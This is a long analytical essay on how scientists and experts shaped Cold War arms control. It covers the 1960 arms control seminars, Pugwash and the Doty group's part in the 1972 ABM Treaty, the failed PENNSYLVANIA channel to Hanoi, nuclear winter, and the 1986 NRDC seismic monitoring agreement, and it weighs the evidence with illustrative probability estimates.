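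The evidence for innovation is good, since the books and essays survive. There is also evidence of retention. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control Projects*, much of the thinking behind arms control in the early 1970s still came from the 1960 project. The Academy had reservations about this, and it convened a new study in 1972 partly because specialists had paid too little attention to whether the purposes of arms control should change. Ideas can be retained because they suit the institutions that use them, whether or not they are still correct.

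Adler presents his account as an alternative to structural realism, the theory that states' behavior depends mainly on how power is distributed among them. A structural realist could reply that two countries able to destroy each other would eventually have seen the danger of a first strike without help from experts at Harvard. Some of the weapons needed to reduce that danger were already on their way. The US Navy had begun developing missile submarines in the mid-1950s, and the first went on patrol in November 1960, before either book from the Summer Study appeared. The experts deserve little credit for these submarines, but they helped explain why the United States might welcome Soviet ones.

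Schelling told a congressional committee in 1969 that people thought differently about arms agreements than they had at the start of the decade, "partly because technological progress obliges us to" and partly because of years of talking, writing and negotiating. The theory probably made the most difference where it recommended something governments were otherwise unlikely to do, such as deliberately leaving their cities without a defence, rather than an obvious precaution such as protecting their missiles.

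### Experts in government posts

Adler's selection step depends heavily on people who moved into government. Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser. Nitze, the physicist Harold Brown and the RAND economist Henry Rowen, all guests at the May 1960 conference, took senior posts in the Defense Department. Kissinger advised the White House part-time. Schelling stayed at Harvard and consulted for the government.

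Senator Hubert Humphrey had written an essay for *Daedalus* on how the government should organise its work on arms control, and he sponsored the law that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961. The agency gave the subject a permanent staff and a budget, and some of that money funded work by members of the group. In 1965, for example, Halperin wrote a study for it on China.

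An expert in office can draft a directive or stop a bad proposal before it reaches the president, which no conference can do. But a president tends to appoint people who already share his aims, and if he had not appointed one arms controller he might have found another. Some sort of arms control agency would also quite possibly have existed without the Boston seminars. Eisenhower had appointed Harold Stassen as his special assistant on disarmament in 1955, and Stassen had worked on aerial inspection, a nuclear freeze and arms reductions well before the seminars began.

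The experts who took office also had less control over policy than their titles suggest. Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the United States was falling behind in missiles. In a 1986 interview, Wiesner said that the campaign made this claim despite his misgivings (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*). The new administration inherited Eisenhower's forces and budget, and Wiesner recalled that "the decision was how much we should add to that". By late 1961 intelligence had shown that the United States was well ahead, but the administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

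Officials did not consistently follow the theory either, and for the first few years the government adopted the arms controllers' vocabulary more fully than their advice. In June 1962 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, said publicly that in a nuclear war the United States should aim to destroy the enemy's military forces, not its civilians. A force able to destroy Soviet missiles would give Soviet leaders a reason to fire them first, even if targeting them may sound more humane than threatening cities. McNamara later moved much closer to the arms controllers' position and worried about the "mad momentum" of weapons programmes.

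### Mixed disciplines or closeness to power

The idea may have come partly from the mixture of people in the room. Physicists knew what the weapons could do, and economists were used to situations where two rivals could both lose. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, where the historian Benjamin Wilson worked on the subject, the concept of "stability" came from other fields, including classical dynamics, economics and cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. Several early arms controllers had trained in those fields.

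The mixture produced more than one idea. Wiesner, who had trained in control systems, wanted comprehensive agreements that would steer the arms race over many years by detecting and correcting problems. CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability* (2014), a summary of a talk by Wilson at Stanford, contrasts this approach with the strategists' preference for static stability, in which each side keeps a force that can survive an attack. *Daedalus* printed essays by both Wiesner and Schelling, but Schelling's version became dominant.

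Schelling's version won even though Wiesner, unlike Schelling, worked in the White House and had personal access to the president. It probably won because it required less of the government. Wiesner's version required the superpowers to build a large system together, while Schelling's allowed each side to begin alone by protecting its own missiles, which military planners already had reasons to do. Schelling saw this advantage at the time, writing that his approach was compatible with national military policy and might eventually win the support of the armed services.

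Wilson's more recent work supports this explanation. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says that American strategists were discussing how to protect retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of strategic stability. The seminars therefore gave an existing policy a more general justification, rather than deducing it from a new theory, and extended it to agreements with the enemy. That extension was new and important, and the mixture of disciplines probably helped, but the idea's later success owed more to its fit with what powerful institutions already wanted.

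### A coalition, and the people outside it

The *Daedalus* authors would fail Haas's test for an epistemic community. They included Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament. Brennan warned readers that even his introductory essay did not represent a consensus. Adler acknowledges the problem and describes the arms controllers as an aggregation of factions that opposed both strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war and campaigners for abolition or world government. Some scientists who favoured disarmament supported arms control only as a temporary measure. The coalition suggests that experts can have influence without the cohesion that, on Cross's hypothesis, makes influence more likely, as long as they agree on the next step.

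Those who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons gave up the most in this coalition. Wilson says arms controllers worked hard to argue that disarmament could not be verified and would be unstable, because the first country to rearm would gain a large advantage. He notes that this suited the weapons contractors and research organisations many of them worked with, and says they consistently argued for more research to make better weapons. He thinks some of them served these interests without realising it.

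Convenience is a good reason to check an argument, but it doesn't make the argument false. Five hidden missiles make little difference if two countries have 100 protected missiles each, but they could be decisive if both countries have promised to have none. Abolitionists need an answer to this problem, whoever raises it. Wilson's stronger evidence is that strategists applied the concept of stability inconsistently, often to defend policies they preferred for other reasons. The worked example shows how easy this would be, since changing the number of warheads assumed necessary to deter an attack can make the same reduction look safe or dangerous. However, many arms controllers later opposed missile defence in public, which is hard to explain if they were simply serving the weapons industry.

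In 1970 The Harvard Crimson also complained that the doctrine did not apply to conventional war, so the nuclear powers could still impose their will on countries without nuclear weapons. The division between arms controllers and the wider peace movement persisted. In 1982, when a popular campaign called for a freeze on nuclear weapons, many arms controllers replied that a freeze would take years to negotiate. The Academy brought the two groups together in 1983 to try to settle some of their differences.

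Some of the arms controllers doubted that their own approach had removed the danger. In December 1974, two years after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, five members of the Harvard-MIT Arms Control Seminar, including Schelling, publicly warned that nuclear war was likely within 25 years unless the superpowers abandoned the arms race and worked to stop nuclear weapons from spreading (The Harvard Crimson, 1974).

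## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and a failed attempt to end the Vietnam War

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred each from defending its whole territory against nuclear missiles. Each country could build ABM systems at only two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Scholars have argued that private meetings of scientists changed a superpower's policy, and their case is probably more detailed for this treaty than for any other Cold War agreement.

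The main puzzle is why the Soviet Union changed its position. It was already building an ABM system around Moscow in the mid-1960s. In February 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, told journalists in London that defensive systems saved lives and did not cause the arms race. That June he rejected the opposite argument from Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense. A year later the Soviet government said it was ready to discuss limits on defensive as well as offensive weapons. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, Soviet negotiators used much the same argument against missile defence that Kosygin had rejected.

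The political scientist Matthew Evangelista thinks scientists helped to bring about this change. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, studies how networks of scientists, physicians and peace activists affected Soviet policy from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. His account of the treaty has four steps:

1. American scientists concluded that missile defences would undermine strategic stability, by giving the other side a reason to build more missiles and by making a first strike more tempting in a crisis.
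2. They persuaded influential Soviet scientists of this at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group led by Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist.
3. The Soviet scientists took the argument to their political leaders.
4. The leaders agreed to limit missile defences partly because of it.

The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt goes further and credits Pugwash and the Doty group with "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". That claim is true only if all four steps hold, and the evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

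### How American scientists persuaded their Soviet colleagues

The Americans had already formed their view when Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against ABM systems at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Ruina had recently directed the Pentagon agency responsible for research on missile defence. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the logic of deterrence on which the argument rested, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so they had little reason to worry that missile defences would make first strikes more tempting.

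The best evidence of persuasion concerns Mikhail Millionshchikov, an engineer who headed the Soviet Pugwash group and became vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Accounts of his views vary, but they suggest that he was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and much more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between. Both were on the side trying to persuade him, and he may have seemed to agree more than he did because he was a polite host. Still, they had observed the change themselves, and most claims about Pugwash rest on weaker evidence.

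The Doty group had met during those months. Its American organisers had tried to arrange private talks with Soviet scientists since 1961, and in 1963 they received money from the Ford Foundation. The first session, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, was off the record, lasted about two weeks and included discussion of anti-missile systems, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*. A Pugwash conference brought together scientists from many countries for a few days, whereas the Doty group allowed a few Americans and Soviets to return to the same disagreement. They kept meeting, with interruptions, until 1975.

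Neither activity cost much compared with the arms race. The American branch of Pugwash had an income of $21,000 in 1964, according to Open Philanthropy, and later received about $20,000 a year from the Ford Foundation for a time. Official permission could be harder to get than money. In the early 1960s the State Department barred members of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

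Rani Martin, a researcher who tested Evangelista's account in 2022, thinks the Soviet scientists probably would not have changed their minds without these meetings. They could read American articles on missile defence, but those were mostly about what was good for the United States. At the meetings, an American could explain why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union, answer objections, and try again six months later. His Soviet colleagues also knew him well enough to judge whether he was sincere.

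But some Soviet citizens reached the same conclusion without attending Pugwash. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership urging it to accept the American proposal to halt missile defences. Evangelista considers such people unusually independent, and Sakharov certainly was. Nikolai Talensky, a retired Soviet general, had taken part in Pugwash but still published a defence of ABM systems in October 1964, several months after the Doty group's first session.

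### What the two sides said in December 1967

A rare record of these talks survives from a meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. Millionshchikov had invited the Americans that October to discuss arms control and "the ABM race in particular", according to *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), a secret American intelligence report. The American group included Doty, Ruina, Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger. A list published by the National Security Archive describes Kissinger as a White House consultant. Several other Soviet guests sat in the back row and took no part in the discussion.

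The minutes, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, show how far the Soviet scientists had moved. They proposed the agenda, which included "ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them thin". In September the American government had announced a light defence intended mainly to stop a small Chinese attack. Doty said that thin systems were not dangerous in themselves, but that each side tended to assume the worst about the other's plans and to overreact. George Rathjens, an American defence analyst, said the United States was putting several warheads on each of its new missiles in response to Soviet ABM work, and was perhaps overreacting.

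The Soviet participants questioned this. Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineer, disputed the claim that missile defences had led to the new American warheads. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked why Americans praised submarines as a secure way to retaliate but worried about Soviet mobile land-based missiles. Rathjens replied that one could count submarines during construction, whereas mobile missiles were easier to hide. This was a reasonable answer, but it also favoured the United States, which had more submarines.

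The Americans had also changed their position. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian, was pleased to hear them discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which he said was very different from what they had said at Udaipur. His government had long wanted to reduce both at the same time. Wiesner explained that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess the effects of missile defence. Evangelista's account is mostly about Americans teaching and Soviets learning. The minutes suggest that by 1967 the two sides were also doing some bargaining over what an agreement should cover, and that the Americans had come closer to the official Soviet position on this point.

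Doty told his hosts that the American group had good contacts in Washington and held views close to the administration's, though its members spoke as individuals. Wiesner suggested that if the participants thought the matter urgent, they could tell their governments so and recommend official talks. Those talks opened nearly two years later, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had delayed them by more than a year.

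### From the scientists to the Soviet leaders

In the Soviet Union, a small group around Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, decided whether to limit missile defences. A scientist who could reach one or two of its members did not need to win over a parliament or the public. Several Pugwash participants had personal or institutional connections to this group. The president of the Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, probably discussed arms control with Pugwash scientists, and he argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive weapons. Shchukin, who had doubted the American argument in December 1967, later joined the Soviet delegation at SALT.

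Soviet leaders had other ways to learn what the scientists were hearing. Evangelista found that the leaders' attention was drawn to a 1967 Pugwash conference at which a leading Soviet scientist favoured limiting ABM systems and a Soviet military official opposed limits. Government officials attended the Moscow meeting that December. One regular Soviet participant worked for the KGB, the state security service, and could have reported directly to the leadership.

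These facts show that the scientists had opportunities to influence the leaders. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* goes further, saying that the physicist Lev Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped to persuade the Soviet government. But almost no document shows a scientist urging Brezhnev or Kosygin to limit missile defences, and no known document shows either leader changing his mind as a result. This gap is unsurprising given Soviet secrecy, but the third step still rests mainly on inference, and the fourth almost entirely.

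Evangelista also points out that Soviet officials later used the scientists' argument, in public and in private talks with the Americans. Someone must have explained it to them, but it need not have been the scientists. On 16 January 1964, shortly before the Udaipur conference, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Foster suggested that both countries could give up large ABM systems, and estimated that one would cost $15–20 billion to build. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes this from Dobrynin's memoirs. McNamara made the case against ABM systems to Kosygin in person in 1967. Soviet negotiators may also have adopted the Americans' language simply because it was the easiest way to signal that they wanted a deal.

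The dates are another difficulty. If Millionshchikov changed his mind in 1964 and had good access to the leadership, why was Kosygin still defending ABM systems in the summer of 1967? Perhaps Millionshchikov did not press the point, or did so and lost to the military. Either way, something besides the scientists' access changed between 1967 and 1969, and there are several possibilities:

- The technology disappointed its sponsors. The Soviet Union completed only about half of the launchers it had first planned around Moscow, which suggests that its leaders had begun to doubt the system.
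- The Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists this approach to parity among the factors that favoured cooperation, along with the cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy.
- Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control agreement of some kind because it would improve relations with Washington.
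- The United States had decided to build an ABM system of its own. Soviet leaders may have cared less about stability than about losing a technological race.

American motives were mixed as well. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union when it negotiated the treaty. If each government had several reasons to sign, it is harder to show that any single argument was decisive.

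### Millionshchikov's report

In September 1972, four months after the signing, Millionshchikov drafted a report for the leadership of the Academy of Sciences on the first fifteen years of Pugwash. He wrote that governments had taken up several of its proposals and used them "in working out international agreements and treaties". His examples were the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed, the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty and the SALT I agreement on offensive weapons.

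This is weaker evidence than it would be from a disinterested official, because Millionshchikov led the group he was assessing. Evangelista and colleagues say that he was seeking to justify continued government support, so he would have had a strong reason to connect Pugwash with recent treaties whether or not it had caused them. At least one item on the list also looks exaggerated, since the Western governments had proposed the terms of the partial test ban before the Pugwash conference usually linked to it.

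Such a motive weakens the claim as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that before reading the report a reader thought it 50% likely that Pugwash had contributed to the ABM Treaty. Suppose also that Millionshchikov would have claimed credit with a probability of 95% if it had contributed and 80% if it had not. Reading the claim should then raise the reader's estimate from 50% to about 54%. The same point would be much stronger evidence if a critic of Pugwash conceded it.

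Another sentence in the report may be more useful. Millionshchikov wrote that the meetings mattered because they brought together people who knew the problems well and could "unofficially inform those government bodies" that handled them officially. His readers knew the Academy and could have noticed if this channel did not exist, so the sentence gives some support to the third step, that scientists passed on what they heard. It does not show whether the information changed a decision.

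### Martin's test of six claims

Martin used the treaty to test six general claims that supporters make about Track II diplomacy. She drew mainly on Evangelista's evidence, so her study is more a check on his reasoning than an independent look at the archives.

| Claim | Martin's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants devise new policy ideas | No positive evidence | The Americans arrived with their argument already formed |
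| Participants change their policy preferences | Strong positive evidence | Millionshchikov's change of mind in 1964 |
| They would not have changed them otherwise | Weak positive evidence | There were few other places to talk, but some Soviet citizens reached the same view by themselves |
| Participants change policy by taking ideas to governments | Weak positive evidence | The scientists had good access, but little record survives of what they said |
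| Talks make each side more confident that the other will keep an agreement | No positive evidence on sharing information, strong evidence on building relationships | The scientists came to trust each other, but probably did not pass that trust on to officials |
| Participants advance solutions that suit both sides and improve policy | Weak positive evidence | The treaty helped relations but did little directly to slow the arms race |

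The first verdict shows that at Pugwash an idea moved from one country to another, whereas Track II is commonly pictured as people from rival states inventing a compromise together. Passing on an idea may be easier to repeat than inventing a compromise, because organisers need only a good argument that one side has not yet taken seriously.

Martin thinks that limiting missile defences was a sensible aim given what scientists knew in the 1960s, and that the treaty made later negotiations easier because each government had at least outwardly accepted the other's need for a deterrent. But the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been close to building a defence against a full-scale attack, so the treaty may have prevented very little that would otherwise have happened soon.

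Readers of the study raised several objections. One asked whether Pugwash was necessary for the treaty or had only helped. Martin answered that if Pugwash had any effect, the Soviet side probably would not have proposed extensive limits, or been enthusiastic about them, without it. She did not think it was strictly necessary for the treaty, because Soviet negotiators might have accepted a similar American proposal during the bargaining, though she thought this unlikely.

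The same reader worried that Martin had picked a famous success. Martin replied that she wanted to know how much good such talks could do at their best, not how much a typical series does. This is a fair defence, within the limits noted earlier. Another question was why so much research focuses on ABM systems when the limits on offensive weapons, signed on the same day, may have mattered more. Martin agreed that those limits probably mattered more, but thought Pugwash had little or no influence on them.

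The most damaging objection concerned Martin's conclusion. She rated the evidence that scientists had changed government policy as weak, yet she called the treaty a big win for Track II and a "proof of concept" that Track II can have very large effects. She also wrote that the leaders were already strongly inclined to accept limits for other reasons. The critic asked her to put probabilities on these claims, which would help show whether they were consistent.

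### Putting numbers on the uncertainty

Martin's main uncertainty is what Soviet leaders believed about missile defence by the time of SALT. Their technical advisers may all have given up on it. In that case the leaders were trading something they thought useless for a treaty they wanted, and the scientists' argument about stability hardly mattered. The other possibility, which Evangelista favours, is that the leaders still hoped missile defence would work. They would then have needed a reason to give it up, and the scientists supplied one. Martin considers the two possibilities about equally likely.

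Suppose that, if the leaders had already given up on missile defence, they would have signed the treaty with a probability of 90% without hearing the stability argument from their own scientists, and 95% after hearing it. Suppose that, if they were still hopeful, the figures would have been 30% and 70%. I have chosen all these numbers for illustration, and Martin gives none of them. The expected effect of hearing the argument is then:

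0.5 × (0.95 − 0.90) + 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.225

The 0.225 is the estimated effect of the scientists' advice. The estimate for the meetings should be lower, because some of the scientists might have been persuaded without them, as Sakharov was, and some might never have spoken to a leader. If there is a 70% chance that the meetings persuaded the scientists, and an 80% chance that the scientists then conveyed the argument to leaders, the meetings made the treaty more likely by 0.225 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 13 percentage points, from about 65% to 78%.

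| Chance that leaders still hoped missile defence would work | Effect of hearing the argument from Soviet scientists | Influence of the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The answer depends heavily on what Brezhnev and Kosygin thought about radars and interceptors, which the available documents do not cover. The calculation also leaves out the fourth possibility listed above, that the leaders feared an American lead in missile defence. If they did, they might have been hopeful about the technology and still have wanted a treaty badly, in which case the 30% would be too low and the influence of the meetings smaller. Martin says that the explanations she does not discuss are weak, but I doubt that this one is weak.

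The numbers are also a partial answer to Martin's critic. A 13-point increase in the chance of a major treaty would be a remarkable return on a few tens of thousands of dollars a year, so she can consistently call the meetings a very good investment while admitting that the treaty would probably have been signed without them. "Proof of concept" is harder to defend, because a proof would require confidence that the meetings mattered, and she thinks there is about an even chance that they hardly did.

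### The channel to Hanoi

While the Doty group was discussing missiles, people from the same circle tried to help end the Vietnam War. The Johnson administration code-named their effort PENNSYLVANIA. It began in June 1967 at a small Pugwash meeting in Paris, where Kissinger and other participants discussed how to get the United States and North Vietnam to talk. The United States was bombing North Vietnam heavily, and its government refused to negotiate until the bombing stopped.

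Two Frenchmen agreed to carry messages. Herbert Marcovitch was a microbiologist active in Pugwash. Raymond Aubrac, a hero of the wartime Resistance, had never been a Pugwash scientist, but he was a friend of Ho Chi Minh, the president of North Vietnam, who had stayed at his house near Paris in 1946. They travelled to Hanoi in July with the State Department's knowledge but no authority to negotiate. Aubrac saw Ho, and he and Marcovitch talked at length with the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, who insisted that the bombing must end before talks could begin but said that the United States could stop without announcing it.

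Kissinger reported this to Washington, where McNamara took a strong interest. In August President Johnson approved a reply, which Kissinger took to the Frenchmen in Paris. In it, the United States offered to stop bombing North Vietnam on the understanding that this would lead promptly to productive talks, and said it would assume that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt. Kissinger also told the two men that American aircraft would stay away from the centre of Hanoi from 24 August, as a sign of good faith and to make the men's next visit safer.

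Before that date, the bombing got much worse. On 20 August American aircraft flew more than 200 sorties against North Vietnam, more than on any previous day of the war, and heavy raids continued for several days. Bad weather had delayed attacks on targets that Johnson had already approved, and the air force went ahead when the weather cleared. North Vietnam refused to give the Frenchmen visas, saying Hanoi was too dangerous, so they had to give the American message to Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris, on 25 August.

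On 11 September Hanoi rejected the offer as an ultimatum, because the Americans had sent it during an escalation and attached conditions to a bombing halt. Kissinger went to Paris and waited, but Bo refused to meet him and would deal only with Marcovitch and Aubrac. Messages went back and forth for several more weeks. Johnson made the offer public in a speech in San Antonio on 29 September, without getting a better answer. On 20 October Bo refused to see even the Frenchmen, and the channel closed.

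The August raids were a serious blunder that made it easy for Hanoi to doubt that the offer was sincere. But better coordination might not have saved the channel. North Vietnam was preparing the large offensive that it launched at the Tet holiday in January 1968, and its leaders hoped to negotiate later from a stronger position. Johnson was sceptical too, and was unwilling to stop the bombing without some assurance that North Vietnam would not use the pause to send more troops south. By October the two governments understood each other's terms fairly well, but did not want to accept them.

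Drawing on previously neglected sources, Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as "icebreakers" during both the Cold War and the Vietnam War, but adds that the sources also show their limits. Those limits were clear at the Moscow meeting in December, two months after the channel closed. Kapitsa called the war a great gulf between the two sides. Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while the United States was on a course that might lead to a military confrontation. Kissinger was sitting across the table, but Doty warned that the group could do little about Vietnam from Moscow.

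### Access without a window of opportunity

Access to leaders does not explain why the ABM effort was more successful than PENNSYLVANIA, which had about the best access a private channel could have. One of PENNSYLVANIA's intermediaries was a personal friend of the North Vietnamese president, and McNamara and Johnson were reading the messages. The scientists who worked on missile defence had no comparable access that historians can document.

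The comparison is imperfect because the two efforts differed in other ways. Marcovitch and Aubrac had three months to carry offers that officials had written, whereas the ABM scientists had years to try to change their colleagues' beliefs. A war in which people are dying every day is also a harder subject than a weapon that may not work. Even so, PENNSYLVANIA shows that getting a message to the right person is not always the main difficulty.

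The history of the ABM Treaty also suggests that a window of opportunity was necessary, and the comparison there is closer because the people and the subject stayed the same. From 1964 to 1967, the Soviet scientists who had accepted the American argument had roughly the access they would have later, but official policy did not visibly change. The argument had a good chance of being useful only when the leaders had other reasons to want a treaty.

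Experts can still have good reason to start work before governments are ready to act. If Millionshchikov and his colleagues did matter, it was because they had already spent several years on the argument when SALT began, and nobody could have built that trust and understanding in a few weeks. Vietnam shows the opposite risk, that governments may no longer need experts as go-betweens once they are ready to talk. Johnson limited the bombing in March 1968, after the Tet offensive, and official talks between the two governments opened in Paris that May.

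## Soviet and Western scientists in the 1980s, and Pugwash after the Cold War

The evidence that scientists influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty stops just short of the Soviet leaders. For the 1980s it goes further, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who became head of the Communist Party in March 1985, was friends with the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. Velikhov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had known Gorbachev since their student days. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) describes him as the most important technical contributor to Gorbachev's efforts to end the nuclear arms race. All four authors worked with Velikhov, so they saw much of what he did but are hardly neutral. A Western scientist who persuaded Velikhov had persuaded someone who could speak directly to Gorbachev, and this is the main reason to think that scientists' influence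 was greatest under Gorbachev.

They may have had some influence before he arrived. From 1981 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences met regularly with a Soviet counterpart, and at these meetings in early 1983 Velikhov discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with the American physicist Richard Garwin. That August the Soviet government suspended its tests of such weapons and proposed a treaty that drew heavily on a draft by Garwin and a colleague. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel says in Physics Today that the discussions helped to persuade the Soviet government. But it also had a new reason to want limits on weapons in space, because in March 1983 President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defences against nuclear missiles, including some defences in orbit.

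Velikhov responded to SDI by founding the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. He told von Hippel that he wanted to reopen the old debate on missile defence with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists would now try to convince Washington through American scientists.

### Nuclear winter

Velikhov's committee also sponsored studies of "nuclear winter". In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* modelling the climate effects of various nuclear wars between the superpowers. They concluded that smoke from the fires could sharply lower temperatures over large areas, as Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) recounts.

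Nuclear explosions set fire to cities and forests, and the fires produce soot that rises and absorbs sunlight high in the atmosphere, leaving the ground below dark and cold. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can stay there for months. The scientists had to assume how many weapons each side would use, what they would hit, how much would burn, how much soot that would make, and how high it would rise. In many scenarios involving several thousand megatons, they calculated that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities might cause months of frost.

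The result is very sensitive to the amount of soot. If one ignores the light that the smoke scatters, the share of sunlight that reaches the ground from directly overhead is roughly

share = e^(−τ)

where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the soot overhead. If τ is 4, about 2% of the light gets through. If the true amount of soot is half as large, τ is 2 and about 14% gets through, seven times as much. Nobody had burned a modern city to find out which figure was nearer.

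Sagan took the theory to the public in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, almost eight weeks before the paper came out. His part in the science had been small. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he mostly removed obstacles, for example by persuading a NASA laboratory director who feared antagonising the Reagan administration to drop his objections. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), Sagan then argued in *Foreign Affairs* for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons, a level at which he thought nuclear winter very unlikely.

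In December 1983, Velikhov and three colleagues testified at a forum on nuclear winter in the US Senate, at the invitation of Senator Edward Kennedy. One of them, Vladimir Aleksandrov, had simulated the effects on a Soviet computer. The Soviet work was much weaker as independent confirmation than it must have seemed to an audience in Washington, because the modellers had taken their war scenarios and soot estimates from the Western studies, choosing the worst cases. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* reported that official statements treated the effects as certain while Soviet scientists privately admitted substantial uncertainty. It also described the Soviet researchers as a small group with little background in climatology.

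The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the heat that oceans store. Researchers who later put that much smoke into three-dimensional models still found cooling, but nothing like the effect Sagan described, the climate modeller Michael MacCracken told Retro Report. Some people began to speak of "nuclear autumn" (The World, 2016). In 2019, however, a team put 150 million tonnes of soot into a modern climate model and again found freezing summers over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Scientists still disagree about whether a war would send up that much soot.

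It is hard to find a policy that the theory of nuclear winter changed. No government adopted Sagan's limit, and the United States and Russia still have several thousand warheads each. The theory also did not clearly favour one policy, since a supporter of SDI could argue that intercepting warheads would mean fewer fires.

Gorbachev's own statements are the best evidence of the scientists' influence. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel 2024), he testified that nuclear winter had increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. In 1988 he told Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence. He gave similar credit to the Pugwash scientists. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, traced the government's "new thinking" to a line in Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto, which led to Pugwash (von Hippel 2024).

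Gorbachev said much the same thing several times, and he may well have meant it. But his compliments also suited their audiences, since he praised Pugwash to its founder and an American astronomer to an American president. In these statements he never named a decision he would otherwise have made differently. Even without knowing anything about soot, he could have concluded that nobody would win a nuclear war.

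### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The agreement to monitor the Soviet test site is a better case to study, because people had to sign papers, issue permits and move equipment, and some of the records survive. On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration replied that the moratorium was propaganda and that nobody could verify it.

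That autumn, at a meeting in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet government might let an outside group place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had meanwhile come up with a similar plan while trying to count secret American tests. He realised that seismic stations outside the Nevada test site could identify the small ones. Cochran (2026) recalls in *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* that he thought nobody would fund a project aimed only at the United States, so a colleague suggested doing it in both countries.

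Cochran first tried to work through diplomats. He drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev and showed them to a young counsellor at the Soviet embassy, who insisted that the letters also ask Reagan to join the moratorium. Cochran says this demand ended the idea. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists then suggested going through the Soviet Academy and invited Cochran to a meeting in Virginia in March 1986, where the Soviet delegates liked the plan.

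Von Hippel had a similar experience in Moscow that April, when he went with a group of parliamentarians to see Shevardnadze. They had tea and cookies, exchanged polite statements and left. He then took the group to Velikhov, who opened by asking, "Do you have any good ideas?" By the end of the meeting they had agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the following month.

Three plans competed at the workshop. One required Reagan to join the moratorium, and another needed the support of the US government. The NRDC's plan, which needed neither, won. Within a week Velikhov had signed an agreement for stations near the test sites in both countries. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, starting with three foundations at a meeting of funders in New York. Its chairman had already briefed the State Department, which neither endorsed nor opposed the project.

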